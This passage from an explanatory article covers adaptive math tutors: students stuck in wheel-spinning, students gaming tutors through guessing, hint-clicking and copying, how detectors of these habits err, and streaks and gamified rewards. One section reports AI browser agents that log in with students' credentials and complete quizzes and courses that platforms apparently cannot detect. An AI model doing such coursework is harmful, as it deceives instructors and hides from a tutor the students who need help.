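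The two groups differed in how they used hints. Some students skipped hints on at least one problem but went to the final hint, which gives the answer, on several others. These students were wheel-spinning about 89 percent of the time. They may be refusing help when they could use it, then copying the answer when they give up.

Wheel-spinning was also more common among students who came back to a skill at short, regular intervals than among those who took some long breaks. Kai and colleagues suggest that more spacing could help, which would fit the research on memory. But teachers partly control when students return to a skill, and a student who comes back after a month may have had a month of lessons since. The evidence for a separate effect of spacing is also weak. Students who used few answer-giving hints and practised at regular intervals were wheel-spinning 78 percent of the time, barely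 above the overall 77 percent. The reported sizes of this group and the heavy hint users add up to more than 8,948, so both percentages are rough.

Students' emotions may also be a sign of wheel-spinning. At a public high school in Quezon City, in the Philippines, trained observers watched students aged 12 to 14 use a tutor on scatterplots and noted every three minutes whether each student seemed confused, bored or absorbed in the work. After adjusting for pretest scores, students who wheel-spun more were more often confused (a correlation of 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1) and less often absorbed (−0.52). The correlation with boredom was weak (0.15) and could be due to chance. The observers saw too little frustration to analyze, and their notes couldn't be matched to the moments when a student was stuck.

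According to Wan and Beck's summary of this work, students got stuck because they lacked prerequisite knowledge, and they gamed the system because they were stuck, rather than the reverse. If that is right, Lena needs someone to explain equivalent fractions, and a badge for effort won't help her much.

### How early a tutor can tell

A detector is useful only if it works before the student has wasted much time. Zhang and colleagues trained several models to predict wheel-spinning after each step of practice. Under the three-in-a-row definition, almost all did badly during the first three steps. By the fourth step, 77 percent of the warnings from one of the best models were right, and it caught 64 percent of the students who went on to wheel-spin. But in the algebra section where wheel-spinning was rarest, every model missed most cases. A very simple model that used only the percentage of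 right answers often did nearly as well as the complicated ones.

*Early Detection of Wheel-Spinning in Cognitive Tutors*, a more recent conference abstract based on 2010 records from 123 geometry students, reports similar results from a model that uses only the sequence of answers. By the fifth problem, the model caught about 75 percent of wheel-spinning cases, with an overall accuracy above 70 percent. That accuracy could still mean many false alarms. If 10 of every 100 pairs ended in wheel-spinning, a detector with a 75 percent catch rate and 70 percent overall accuracy would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly flag about 27 others.

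The detectors' task is also easier than it seems, because they predict whether a student will meet a definition that depends on the same right and wrong answers they use as input. A student who misses her first four problems, for example, has only six left in which to get three in a row. Predicting whether she will still know the skill later is much harder. Given one productive student and one wheel-spinning student, the model that Kai and colleagues built could tell which was which about 68 percent of the time, or 64 percent for students who weren't in its training data, compared with 50 percent by chance. Wang, Kai and Baker (2020), in *Early Detection of Wheel-Spinning in Assistments*, later built detectors that also distinguish students who quit.

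Response times might add information, but they are hard to interpret. *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (2026), which uses records from eight classroom deployments of algebra tutors, points out that a long pause by a student with little knowledge may mean either idling or unproductive struggle. A tutor that treats the pause as idling may tell a confused student to try harder.

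### Ways out of the loop

The simplest remedy is a cap on attempts. ASSISTments has a daily limit, which also forces some spacing because a student who hasn't finished has to return another day. But a cap doesn't teach the student anything. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor moved students to the next section after a certain number of problems even if they hadn't mastered the skills. Under that rule, Lena would start equations with fractions while still unable to add fractions.

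A better response might be to send Lena back to a prerequisite, such as equivalent fractions. Wan and Beck found that students with the weakest knowledge of the prerequisites wheel-spun on the later skill 50 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those with the strongest. But performance on two randomly chosen skills predicted wheel-spinning about as well. Poor results on equivalent fractions may therefore be a sign that a student struggles with mathematics in general, and that reviewing one topic won't be enough. The tutor also often has no record of a student's work on the prerequisite, because teachers mostly assign new topics, so it would first have to test Lena on a few equivalent fractions problems.

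Extra exercises alone may not help much. In the Quezon City study, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the students to a version of the tutor with an animated character that gave additional exercises when a student tried to game the system. The average rate of wheel-spinning was 37 percent both with and without the character. Its designers built the character to reduce gaming, though, so this wasn't a fair test of exercises meant for stuck students.

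Alerting the teacher seems more promising, because a teacher can ask Lena how she got 2/7. Erlwanger uncovered Benny's invented rules in the same way. False alarms also do fairly little harm, since a teacher can see within a minute or two that a student is doing fine. But a busy teacher who got 27 unnecessary alerts for every seven or eight useful ones would soon ignore them all. The tutor could reduce false alarms by waiting until the student has done a few more problems, or by alerting the teacher only when several signs point to trouble. Researchers would still need to run trials to find out whether such alerts help students learn, because most studies so far have gone no further than prediction.

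Researchers have also tried to improve the stopping rule itself. Sapountzi, Bhulai and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Stopping Rules in Bayesian Adaptive Mastery Assessment*, note that some rules never stop for wheel-spinning students, because more questions make the estimate neither higher nor more certain. They describe an alternative that stops when another answer is unlikely to change the prediction. Write P(C) for the predicted chance of a right answer, at step t and at the next step. The tutor stops when

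P( |P(C at t) − P(C at t + 1)| < 0.01 ) > 0.95

The tutor stops once it calculates at least a 95 percent chance that the next answer will change its prediction by less than one percentage point. This can happen because the student has mastered the skill or because she is not making progress, so the tutor must then check whether the prediction is high or low. Zhang and colleagues used an extended version of this rule as their second definition of wheel-spinning.

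The rule depends on the quality of the model behind it. With the settings from Lena's BKT example, a long run of errors leaves the predicted chance of a right answer at about 28 percent. One right answer would raise it to about 50 percent. The model therefore predicts a 28 percent chance of a large change, far above the 5 percent that the rule allows, so the tutor keeps giving her problems and only a cap would stop it.

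Sapountzi and colleagues propose a different method that balances the length of an assessment against the certainty of its result, separately for each student. It also gives more credit for fast correct answers, which makes sense for multiplication facts but could penalize slow, careful students. They tested it only on simulated students.

Any of these rules will sometimes stop a student who was about to succeed. *Wheel-spinning in a game-based learning environment for physics* (Palaoag, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2016) found that persistence made both success and wheel-spinning more likely, so a rule that ends persistence early will prevent some of each. In the ASSISTments records from 2010–11, about 45 percent of pairs hadn't reached three in a row by the tenth problem. Most of these had already quit, and only about 8 percent of all pairs were still going. Another 4 percent of all pairs reached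 three in a row by the thirtieth problem, so roughly half of the students who carried on eventually succeeded.

Luck could explain much of that success. Stuck students in these records got about 36 percent of problems right, and at that rate a student who learns nothing still has a 46 percent chance of getting three correct answers in a row somewhere in the next 20 problems. The later question that Kai and colleagues used is a better test of learning, and at least 23 percent of their persistent students passed it, which is too many to give up on after ten problems.

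How much an early stop harms these students depends on what the tutor does next. If it pauses fractions practice, alerts the teacher and sets 1/3 + 1/4 again two weeks later, a student who was close to success loses very little. If it moves her on for good, she may never learn to add fractions.

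## How students satisfy the software without learning

A student who is stuck on a fractions problem can often get past it by exploiting the way the software responds, which researchers call gaming the system. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes this from cheating because the student uses loopholes without breaking the rules, much as test-preparation companies teach students to guess well on the SAT, an American college admission test.

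Students have gamed teaching software for almost as long as it has existed. In *Gaming the System*, Baker traces the first report to 1973, when students worked at teletype machines, and recalls that one high-school student called it "sleazing". In *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) report that 10 to 40 percent of students do it at least some of the time across the systems studied.

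### Guessing, clicking through hints, and copying

Suppose the tutor asks Lena which of four fractions equals 1/3 + 1/4, and she clicks them in order until one turns green. She needs at most four clicks, and the program counts the problem as completed. If the problem has a text box instead, she can type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

Cognitive Tutors guard against this by counting only the first try at each step toward mastery. But one first try in four will be right by luck. Under a rule of three right answers in a row, Lena would need 84 problems on average. At two and a half clicks per problem and two seconds per click, that would take her seven minutes. A patient student may also advance without lucky guesses. Baker and colleagues point out that a tutor eventually runs out of problems and repeats old ones, and teachers told the researchers that they sometimes moved students on to keep them from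 falling too far behind.

Students can also use hints to complete problems without learning. *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) examines ASSISTments problems in which the first hint gave the first step, the second showed a similar problem worked out, and the third gave the full solution. A student can click through all three without reading and copy the answer. If the program counts only unaided first tries, the student's mastery estimate falls while the number of completed problems rises. If it counts only the final answer, both rise.

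*Avoiding Help Avoidance* (Maniktala, Cody and colleagues, 2020) notes that other students avoid help even when they need it, so designers can't simply take the hints away. When one tutor instead put a delay between hints, students found a different way to game it.

*A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System*, by Li, Zou and colleagues, documents copying on Kupei, a platform that Chinese after-school centers use with students in grades 4 to 9. Kupei gives questions in sets of up to five. Some students typed random answers through one set after another until the program began repeating questions. By then they could remember the right answers or look them up in their own problem history. Others opened a set, read the questions, quit, found the answers elsewhere and came back within ten minutes to type them in.

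Copying distorts the mastery estimate more than guessing or hint clicking does, because copied answers are right on the first try. Kupei uses BKT, checks its estimate after three questions and moves the student on if the estimate exceeds 0.95. With the settings from Lena's earlier example, three copied answers would raise the estimate from 0.3 to 0.98, the same increase as if she had worked them out herself.

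Li and colleagues then limited how many sets a student could do before a 36-hour wait, and added a warning and compulsory videos or notes. In mathematics, quitting to find answers fell by nearly two-thirds over the next 15 days compared with the previous 15. Running through the sets to collect answers fell by only about a fifth, which could be due to chance.

### Gaming in five classrooms

For the 2004 study, Baker and colleagues watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 in five suburban American classrooms. The students used tutoring software on scatterplots for two class periods and took a test on drawing a scatterplot before and after. Two observers watched the students one at a time in a fixed order, for 20 seconds each, looking out of the corner of an eye so that nobody would know whose turn it was. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

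Students spent only 3 percent of the time gaming, compared with 11 percent on off-task talk, and the observers saw about a quarter of them game at least once. Yet students who gamed more scored lower on the final test (correlation −0.38). This link was about as strong as the one between first and final test scores (0.32), though in the opposite direction. The correlation for off-task talk was −0.19, which could be due to chance. Adjusting for prior knowledge and general achievement barely weakened the result for gaming.

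The eight heaviest gamers averaged 44 percent on the final test, while students who were never seen gaming averaged 78 percent. But the heavy gamers had also started far behind, at 8 percent against 49. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with 24 students who had started equally low and were never seen gaming. Those students averaged 68 percent. The 24-point gap is large, but it rests on eight heavy gamers, and a gap that size would turn up about one time in ten even if gaming made no difference. The observers also watched each student for less than three minutes in total, so a student seen gaming in one observation out of eight counted as a heavy gamer.

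In 2010, Gong and colleagues also found that students who gamed the software showed little or no improvement with practice, according to *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). This may partly be because the log usually records an error when a student clicks to the last hint, even if she reads the solution and learns from it. Measures from outside the software don't have this problem, and Vanacore and colleagues cite studies that link gaming to lower state test scores and lower college enrollment.

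### How detectors work and where they err

Observers can't sit in every classroom, so researchers build programs that detect gaming in the logs. Human coders read short stretches of a log, often 20 seconds or eight actions long, and label each one as gaming or not. Researchers then write rules based on how the coders decide, or use machine learning to derive rules from the labels.

One well-known detector has 13 rules for identifying when students are gaming the system. One rule applies when a student enters a wrong answer, then a similar wrong answer in the same place, then another similar answer. If a student types 5/12, 6/12 and 7/12, the detector labels all three as gaming, even if she miscounted twice and then corrected herself.

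Huang, Dang and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* (2022), applied this detector to 129 students using an algebra tutor. It flagged 18 percent of their actions, compared with 3.5 and 6.8 percent in earlier studies of other mathematics tutors, and the flags had no relation to how much students learned. The cause was the format of the exercises, since drop-down menus set off the detector's rules far more often than text boxes did. In one version of the tutor, the menus came in later units, which stronger students reached sooner, so those students appeared to game the tutor more.

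Huang and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each student's behavior with that of other students on the same kind of exercise. In three datasets, the corrected scores tracked learning better than the raw flags did.

Detectors also lose accuracy as students and software change, and the more complex machine-learning ones seem to do so faster. Vanacore and colleagues chose simple rules for that reason. Their detector flagged only 4.6 percent of 20-second clips, but 94 percent of students had at least one flagged clip, so a teacher who treated a single flag as misconduct would accuse nearly every student.

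### What gaming does to the learner model

Developers usually fit knowledge-tracing models to old logs, so gaming by one group of students can distort a tutor's estimates for later students. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by treating gaming as data poisoning, a computer security term for corrupting a model with misleading examples. They used about 943,000 ASSISTments records from 1,709 students and 240,000 actions by 59 users of the Cognitive Tutor. They altered the training data at rates of 5, 25 and 50 percent, fitted the models and tested their predictions on unaltered records.

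The researchers imitated random guessing by changing right answers to wrong ones and setting the response time to one second. They imitated hint abuse by inserting three to five hint requests within a few seconds and following about half of these bursts with a right answer. They imitated a student working through the options by creating quick runs of wrong answers that ended in a right one.

They tested Bayesian knowledge tracing, deep knowledge tracing and the additive factors model, a regression that accounts for how often a student has practiced a skill. The table shows the change in how well the models told right answers from wrong ones.

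| Simulated behavior | Average change | Largest drops |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −15.2% | −28.1% (additive factors, Cognitive Tutor data); −23.8% (deep knowledge tracing, ASSISTments data) |
| Hint abuse (ASSISTments data only) | −1.8% | −8.6% (additive factors) |
| Working through the options | About 0 | −5.2% (additive factors, ASSISTments data) |

The result for guessing probably overstates the danger, because the simulation only turned right answers into wrong ones, while a real guesser gets some right. Gaming also rarely makes up half of what students do, and the drops at 50 percent gaming were two to three times as large as those at 5 percent.

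The small effects in the other two rows are less reassuring than they look, because a model can predict answers well even when its estimates of what students know are wrong. BKT can fit gamed answers by raising its guess parameter. Suppose copied answers push that parameter from 0.2 to 0.4. In Lena's earlier example, a right answer she worked out herself would raise her estimate from 0.3 to 0.54 instead of 0.69, and she would need four right answers in a row to pass instead of three. Students who never game would have to do an extra problem on every skill because other students copied answers. Liu and colleagues measured only predictions and left the effect on mastery decisions to later work.

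### Why students do it

Gaming is linked to low scores but may not cause them. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial that Vanacore and colleagues analyzed, in which 779 students at nine schools worked on algebra problems in ASSISTments. About half could ask for hints and keep answering until they were right. The others had one try per problem and saw hints and results only after finishing the set, so they couldn't click through hints or test one option after another. If these habits alone explained the low scores, students prone to gaming should have caught up once the software blocked the habits.

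Immediate help raised final scores by 0.18 SD for the quarter of students least prone to gaming the software and made almost no difference for the quarter most prone to it (−0.02 SD). By the trial's estimates, the adjusted gap between these two groups was about 0.87 SD with immediate help and 0.67 SD without it, so removing immediate help narrowed the gap by less than 25%.

Gaming may still account for the rest. A student in the delayed group could still type anything and move on, and students prone to gaming had tended to rush through the tests beforehand. Vanacore and colleagues also had to estimate who in the delayed group would have gamed if they could, so the figures are rough. Still, the result suggests that gaming is partly a symptom. Software that responds to gaming with rebukes or extra exercises provides further evidence, since it has reduced gaming more reliably than it has improved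 learning.

Boredom alone seems a weak explanation for gaming. In the 2004 classrooms, the heaviest gamers spent 15 percent of their time on other off-task behavior, almost the same as students who never gamed (14 percent). Baker notes that students in American classrooms often relieve boredom by going off task, so bored gamers would presumably have chatted more too. Dislike of the subject may matter more. In the ASSISTments trial, students with stronger negative reactions to mathematics gamed more. Anxious students gamed less, perhaps because they worked more cautiously.

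The evidence that students game because they are confused is stronger. None of the eight heaviest gamers in 2004 had scored above 17 percent on the first test, and in the ASSISTments trial low state test scores were among the clearest predictors of gaming. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game on the steps they find hardest, which would explain how 3 percent of class time could matter so much. But confusion can't fully explain gaming either, since three times as many students with equally low scores never gamed while the observers were watching.

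*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines what students think while they game a tutor. Ten university students talked aloud as they solved chemistry problems with a tutor, and coders labeled 39 of 117 stretches of the log as gaming. Students said more during gaming stretches, averaging 105 words compared with 74 in the others. They were also more likely to read out or restate what the tutor had told them (46 percent of gaming stretches compared with 24 percent of the others) and less likely to state a plan (21 percent compared with 27 percent). One student read a hint aloud and then immediately said, "I'll just put 3204 here."

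Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaming may be a form of self-regulation, in which students manage their own effort but aim to finish instead of learn. The recordings make it hard to claim that these students were disengaged. However, the coders labeled gaming by looking for hint requests and repeated errors, and a student who is thinking aloud will naturally read hints out and remark on her errors. The difference in planning rests on 8 of 39 stretches against 21 of 78. Ten adults with a researcher beside them may also behave differently from a class of twelve-year-olds. Baker recalls a colleague whose students stopped gaming in the laboratory as soon as she told them to, while students in classrooms usually started again once the teacher walked away.

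Some gaming may be a sensible response to bad exercises. A student made to do her eighteenth easy rectangle problem loses very little by clicking through it. In the ASSISTments trial, nobody gamed on 74 percent of the problems, and students gamed "check all that apply" questions more than those that required a typed answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of algebra lessons in which features such as poorly designed toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56 percent of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. That figure is uncertain because the researchers coded 79 possible differences among just 22 lessons, so some combination was likely to fit well by chance.

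Bad exercises are a poor explanation for the heavy gaming of the software in the 2004 study, though. The students who did it still had almost everything to learn about scatterplots, and most of their equally weak classmates learned a good deal from the same exercises.

### AI agents that do the coursework

Rapid guessing, hint clicking and copying require the student to be at the keyboard, but an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser on someone's behalf, can do the work without her. California Virtual Campus's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) relayed reports from community college instructors that agents could log in to Canvas, a widely used course platform, with a student's own credentials and complete quizzes, discussions and assignments. The submitted work was mostly indistinguishable from a person's, and colleges said that Canvas had no tools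 to identify or block it. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* describes the same activity as currently undetectable in Brightspace, another course platform.

Products built for the purpose soon followed. *Agentic AI Can Complete Whole Courses for Students. Now What?* (Scapin, 2026) described Einstein, an agent that logs in to Canvas and completes entire online courses. In *智能体成“逃课神器”* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 cited an August 2026 New York Times report that some American students were handing whole courses to agents while they scrolled on their phones or played games. In November, the Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) described another new agent, which completes and submits college homework automatically.

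Universities are starting to doubt the assignments themselves. A committee at MIT concluded that AI can complete almost all written assignments for the university's undergraduates (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). A Berkeley professor lost faith in homework grades as well as online exams (Cawley, 2026, *'Online exams are now a waste of time'*).

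These cases come from colleges, and they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how many students use them. But an agent would face much the same task in an adaptive tutor that a student uses at home in a browser, usually with easier exercises. If Lena handed her fractions practice to an agent, the tutor would record right first answers, finished lessons and an unbroken streak, and it would mark a skill as mastered after three answers. A gaming detector would probably miss this, because it looks for repeated errors and bursts of hint requests, and a capable agent produces neither. The agent's speed might reveal it, and California Virtual Campus suggests checking how long students spend on assessments, but an agent can also work slowly.

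A student who games the tutor leaves errors that might lead a teacher to check on her, but when an agent does her work, the log contains no sign that she needs help. Using that log to fit the tutor's model also skews its estimates for other students. Suppose 30 percent of students know a skill before they start, and 10 percent use an agent regardless of what they know. About 37 percent will then appear to have known the skill, and a tutor fitted to their logs will start every later student with too high an estimate.

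Supervised or handwritten exams would catch much of this, but California Virtual Campus warns that they would be hardest on working adults, students with disabilities and others who depend on studying fully online.

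## Points, streaks, monitoring and penalties

A mastery rule determines which problem Lena sees next, but it doesn't give her a reason to open the program tonight. So companies and schools add rewards, and sometimes penalties. Researchers use the term "gamification" for the use of points, badges, leaderboards and similar game features outside games.

Points usually reward whatever the tutor already counts, so they have the same weaknesses as those measures. Suppose Lena gets ten points for every finished lesson. A lesson on one-step equations takes her two minutes, and a lesson on adding fractions takes twelve. Repeating equations she mastered last month earns her points six times as fast as learning to add fractions. If a leaderboard ranks the class by points, the students at the top may be those who first noticed that easy lessons earn points faster.

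### How a streak works

A streak counts the days in a row on which a student has done some minimum amount of work. On the language app Duolingo, the minimum is one lesson, and missing a day normally ends the streak. Duolingo explains in a blog post that people's reasons for continuing a streak change as it grows. Going from two days to three feels like progress because it lengthens the streak by 50 percent. Going from 200 to 201 adds only 0.5 percent, and by then people keep going largely because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Smashing Magazine's *Designing A Streak System* (2026) makes the same point about exercise streaks: a person who has almost nothing to lose on day 3 is probably thinking more about protecting the count than about exercise by day 219.

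Suppose Lena is on day 219 of learning Spanish and remembers the app at 10:50 p.m. A new lesson on the past tense would take her fifteen minutes, and repeating an old one on greetings would take three. Either would save her streak, so she repeats the greetings. If she had a Streak Freeze, which costs about 200 gems, the app's play money, she could miss one day without losing her streak.

A streak count can also favor the student who does less. Five minutes a day keeps a streak going and adds up to 35 minutes a week. A student who works for 40 minutes on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays does more than three times as much, but she would need four freezes a week to keep her streak. Still, a daily rule has an advantage over an ordinary mastery rule because it encourages students to space out their practice.

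### What Duolingo's experiments measure

Duolingo runs experiments on the streak, and both results in its post concern whether people come back. A new animation for extending a streak made brand-new learners 1.7 percent more likely to be using the app seven days later. If that is a relative increase, and 40 percent would have stayed anyway, the new figure is about 40.7 percent. Letting learners hold two Streak Freezes at a time raised the number of people active each day by 0.38 percent. Because Duolingo has millions of users, these small increases amount to thousands of people.

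Jackson Shuttleworth, who manages Duolingo's retention team, seems to judge features the same way. In a podcast interview excerpted in Lenny Distilled's *Jackson Shuttleworth*, he says that a feature is "more retentive" when it is easy to understand, and that loss aversion sets in at about seven days. A summary of the interview, Podcasts Distilled's *Behind the product*, recommends a simple requirement such as one lesson a day because it keeps more users.

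Neither experiment in the post measured how much anyone learned. The closest figure is that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to complete their course, but this could be true even if streaks had no effect. Suppose one new learner in five is determined and the rest are casual. Suppose also that 10 percent of the determined learners and 1 percent of the casual ones finish the course, with or without a streak. If 80 percent of the determined learners and 20 percent of the casual ones reach seven days, the group that gets there will be half determined and half casual, and 5.5 percent of it will finish. About 1.5 percent of everyone else will finish, which gives the same ratio of 3.6.

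The company has also published studies of its learners' reading and listening scores. But the scores of people who got far into a course can't show whether the streak helped them get there. A better test would be to give a short language exam to everyone in both groups of a streak experiment, including those who had stopped using the app.

### Rewards that reduce interest

Psychologists have worried for decades that rewards can spoil an activity people already enjoy. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, they put the pens out again during free play. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9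 percent of their time drawing, compared with about 17 percent for those who got nothing and 18 percent for those who got the surprise. Because the surprise certificate did no harm, the drop in interest seems to have come from drawing in order to get a reward.

In a 1999 review of 128 experiments on rewards, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found that most promised rewards reduced people's interest in a task, while praise tended to increase it. The reduction appeared mainly with tasks that people already found interesting. A badge might therefore make mathematics less interesting to a student who does puzzles for fun, but a student who would never practise fractions by choice has little interest to lose.

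The classroom study that critics of gamification cite most often is by Hanus and Fox (2015), whose abstract Ravitch (2017) reprints. They surveyed 71 students in two courses four times over a 16-week semester. Both courses had the same curriculum, but one added a leaderboard and badges. Students in that course became less motivated and less satisfied than those in the other, and their lower motivation was linked to lower final exam scores. The study ran longer than most, but it compared only two classes, so any other difference between them, such as the time of day or the mix of students, could explain part of the result.

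### Why the average effect is still positive

Reviews that combine many trials mostly find benefits from gamification. *The Gamification of Learning* (Sailer and Homner, 2019) found average gains of 0.49 SD in knowledge and thinking skills, 0.36 in motivation and 0.25 in behavior, although only the first held up well in the more rigorous studies. A 2020 review of academic performance, summarized in the University of Zurich's *Bai et al. (2020)*, found a gain of 0.50 SD. *Gamification on Mathematics Engagement and Motivation in Secondary School and Higher Education* (Ratinho, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of 0.38 SD in motivation across 11 trials. The review also covered 34 studies that couldn't be included in the average, mostly because they had no control group. Only four of the 45 studies reported negative effects.

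These averages are compatible with failures like the one Hanus and Fox reported. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025) found an average gain in motivation of 0.65 SD among school pupils. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that the true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.65 as well. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one gamified program in six lowers motivation.

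A reward can also improve results without making students more interested in the subject. Ferriz Valero et al. (2020) compared 62 trainee physical education teachers in a gamified course with 65 in an ordinary one. The gamified group did better on the final exam and became more driven by outside rewards and pressures, but their interest in the subject itself did not grow. The course was a success judged by grades alone, but it may not have made students more likely to keep studying afterwards.

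The kind of game feature may matter too. In 2025, Dai and colleagues pooled 37 studies and found an average gain of 0.57 SD. Clearing House Unterricht's *Von Wettkämpfen zu Rollenspielen* (2025), a German review of their work, reports that points, badges and progress bars had no effect when used alone. The accompanying table, *Einzelbefunde der Metaanalyse im Überblick* (2025), puts the effect at 0.04 SD, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.14. Adding a challenge, such as a competition or rising difficulty, raised the average to 0.49 SD. If this is right, the features that are easiest to add to a tutor are the least useful on their own.

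That conclusion calls for caution because only four of the 37 studies used points and badges alone, and the 2020 review found no significant difference between types of game features. Dai and colleagues also count attitudes and beliefs as learning outcomes, and these make up 96 of their 182 results. The type of feature doesn't explain the disappointing results of Hanus and Fox's course either. It used a leaderboard, which Dai and colleagues classify as a challenge, and courses in that group usually did well.

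Some of the variation comes from differences between students. In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues analyzed 1,976 seventh-graders from the larger trial that also tested immediate and delayed hints in ASSISTments. Some students were randomly assigned to play one of two algebra games for nine half-hour sessions. Compared with ordinary ASSISTments exercises, DragonBox raised algebra scores by about 0.08 SD, whether or not students were prone to gaming the system. From Here to There made almost no difference for the average student (0.01 SD) and probably lowered the scores of those most prone to gaming by about 0.07 SD.

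Both programs let students move the parts of an equation around and replay problems. But DragonBox starts with pictures instead of mathematical symbols and has the obvious goal of freeing a dragon from a box. In From Here to There, students look for the most efficient route to a solution and have to work out how the scoring works. Vanacore and colleagues suggest that this may have frustrated students who were already struggling. The effects are small and uncertain, and the games also taught algebra differently, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the game features.

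### The case for rewarding effort

Rewards can get a student to practise when she otherwise wouldn't. Marissa Sharif, who studies motivation at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that a lot of research shows incentives work, and that they can work better when they account for how people behave. Vanacore and colleagues cite a study in which rewards led students to spend more time on problems and replay them more often. They also cite earlier work in which game-style feedback on performance increased persistence, and more persistent students seemed to benefit more from the program. In another study, however, rewards improved only students' opinion of the program.

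A large experiment in Houston suggests that paying students can greatly increase how much they practice while raising their test scores only slightly. In the 2010–11 school year, the economists Roland Fryer and Richard Holden randomly chose 25 of 50 elementary schools to pay fifth-graders two dollars for every objective they mastered in a mathematics program. Parents and teachers could earn money too. Students in the paid schools mastered about one standard deviation more objectives than the others. Their scores on the state mathematics test rose by less than a tenth of that, and their reading scores fell by about as much, perhaps because they spent less time on reading.

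The students did learn some mathematics. But if the schools had judged the scheme by mastered objectives, they would have overestimated its benefit roughly tenfold and missed the loss in reading. A school that pays for practice should therefore test what students can do without the program, and also test them in the subjects it doesn't pay for.

### Scooter the Tutor

Some tutors also penalize students. IXL takes points away for errors, and Kupei makes students wait 36 hours after too many sets of questions. Alpha School, a private school built around software lessons, gives prizes and uses software to flag unproductive habits, which it calls "anti-patterns".

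The best-studied penalty came from Scooter the Tutor, an animated puppy that Baker and colleagues added to the scatterplot tutor from their earlier classroom study. They reported an experiment with Scooter in 2006. He looked happy as long as a student worked normally. When a detector found signs of gaming, he looked sad and then angry, and told the student to work more carefully. If she still got the answer by gaming, he gave her extra exercises on the step she had bypassed. The exercises gave her a second chance to learn the material and meant that gaming no longer saved her any work.

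*The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics* (Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the American results. Students gamed less with Scooter. Those who got the most extra exercises learned more than those who got fewer, whereas in classes without Scooter, the students who gamed most learned least. But average learning did not differ between the tutor with Scooter and the tutor without it. The students Scooter helped were the ones it corrected most often, and they liked it least.

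Baker, Corbett and Koedinger's *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* describes two students from that experiment, under the names Pat and Chris, whose results suggest how the extra exercises may have worked. Both initially chose the wrong kind of variable for a scatterplot, and observers saw each of them gaming about 10 percent of the time. Pat, whose tutor had no Scooter, gamed 19 times on the steps for choosing variables and still got them wrong on the final test. Chris gamed 32 times on the same steps, got six sets of extra exercises, and chose the right variables on the final test.

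Chris never stopped gaming, so the exercises probably helped by teaching the skill rather than by discouraging gaming. But Chris also completed about six problems to Pat's four, which alone might explain some of the difference. With only two students, the comparison illustrates the first explanation but is too small to establish it.

Scooter had a different effect in Quezon City, according to the same study of Philippine students that reported on wheel-spinning. Students with Scooter gamed 18.8 percent of the time, compared with 12.0 percent for those without. Many told the researchers that they had gamed on purpose to get the extra exercises, which they found helpful but which the designers had meant partly as a deterrent. They also liked Scooter, and rated their agreement that Scooter genuinely cared about their learning at 5.55 out of 6.

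The learning result wasn't replicated either. Average test scores rose from 17 to 61 percent, with no significant difference between the two versions of the tutor. Students who got more exercises learned no more than the rest. The evidence for Scooter's effect on learning therefore comes from the American experiment, where the researchers did not randomly choose which students got many exercises.

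Other designers have tried encouragement instead. Education Week (2009) describes tutors with animated characters that congratulated students on their effort. Students' average achievement rose, and they became more likely to believe they were good at mathematics. But boys who wanted to move on often switched the characters off.

### Public points and rankings

Some rewards penalize the students who don't get them. Someone is always last on a leaderboard, and a student who improves exactly as fast as her classmates will never rise. Ratinho and colleagues cite a study in which hard-to-earn badges and persistently low rankings reduced engagement, particularly among weaker students. The University of Zurich's summary lists anxiety and jealousy among the reasons students gave for disliking gamification. Ratinho and colleagues recommend limiting competition and showing students their own progress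 instead.

ClassDojo, a classroom app rather than a tutor, lets teachers award individual children points for behavior and communicate with parents. *Decoding ClassDojo* (Williamson, 2017) cites the company's 2016 claim that more than 3 million teachers and 35 million children were using it. Teachers kept sticker charts long before ClassDojo, but a chart comes down at the end of the year. An article in The Conversation criticizes ClassDojo for creating lasting records of children's behavior and for relying on surveillance and competition. According to its headline, such tracking encourages compliance instead of learning.

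Jamie Manolev, an Australian researcher who studies the app, told EducationHQ that it "governs student behaviour with numbers". He worries that teachers and school leaders will come to understand a child mainly through her score. He has also argued that constant surveillance makes children more anxious and less willing to take risks. That would be a serious problem in mathematics, where students learn much from wrong answers.

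These concerns are plausible, but they come from critical analysis of the app and its use, not from trials comparing similar classes with and without it, so they can't show how often the harms occur. Defenders can reasonably reply that the app is free and easy to use, and that a calm classroom helps children learn.

### Monitoring attention

A tutor that penalizes inattention first has to detect it. Software can use a webcam to estimate where a student's face and eyes are pointing, and some systems also try to read emotions from facial expressions. Simpler tools record mouse movements and count the minutes when the mouse is still.

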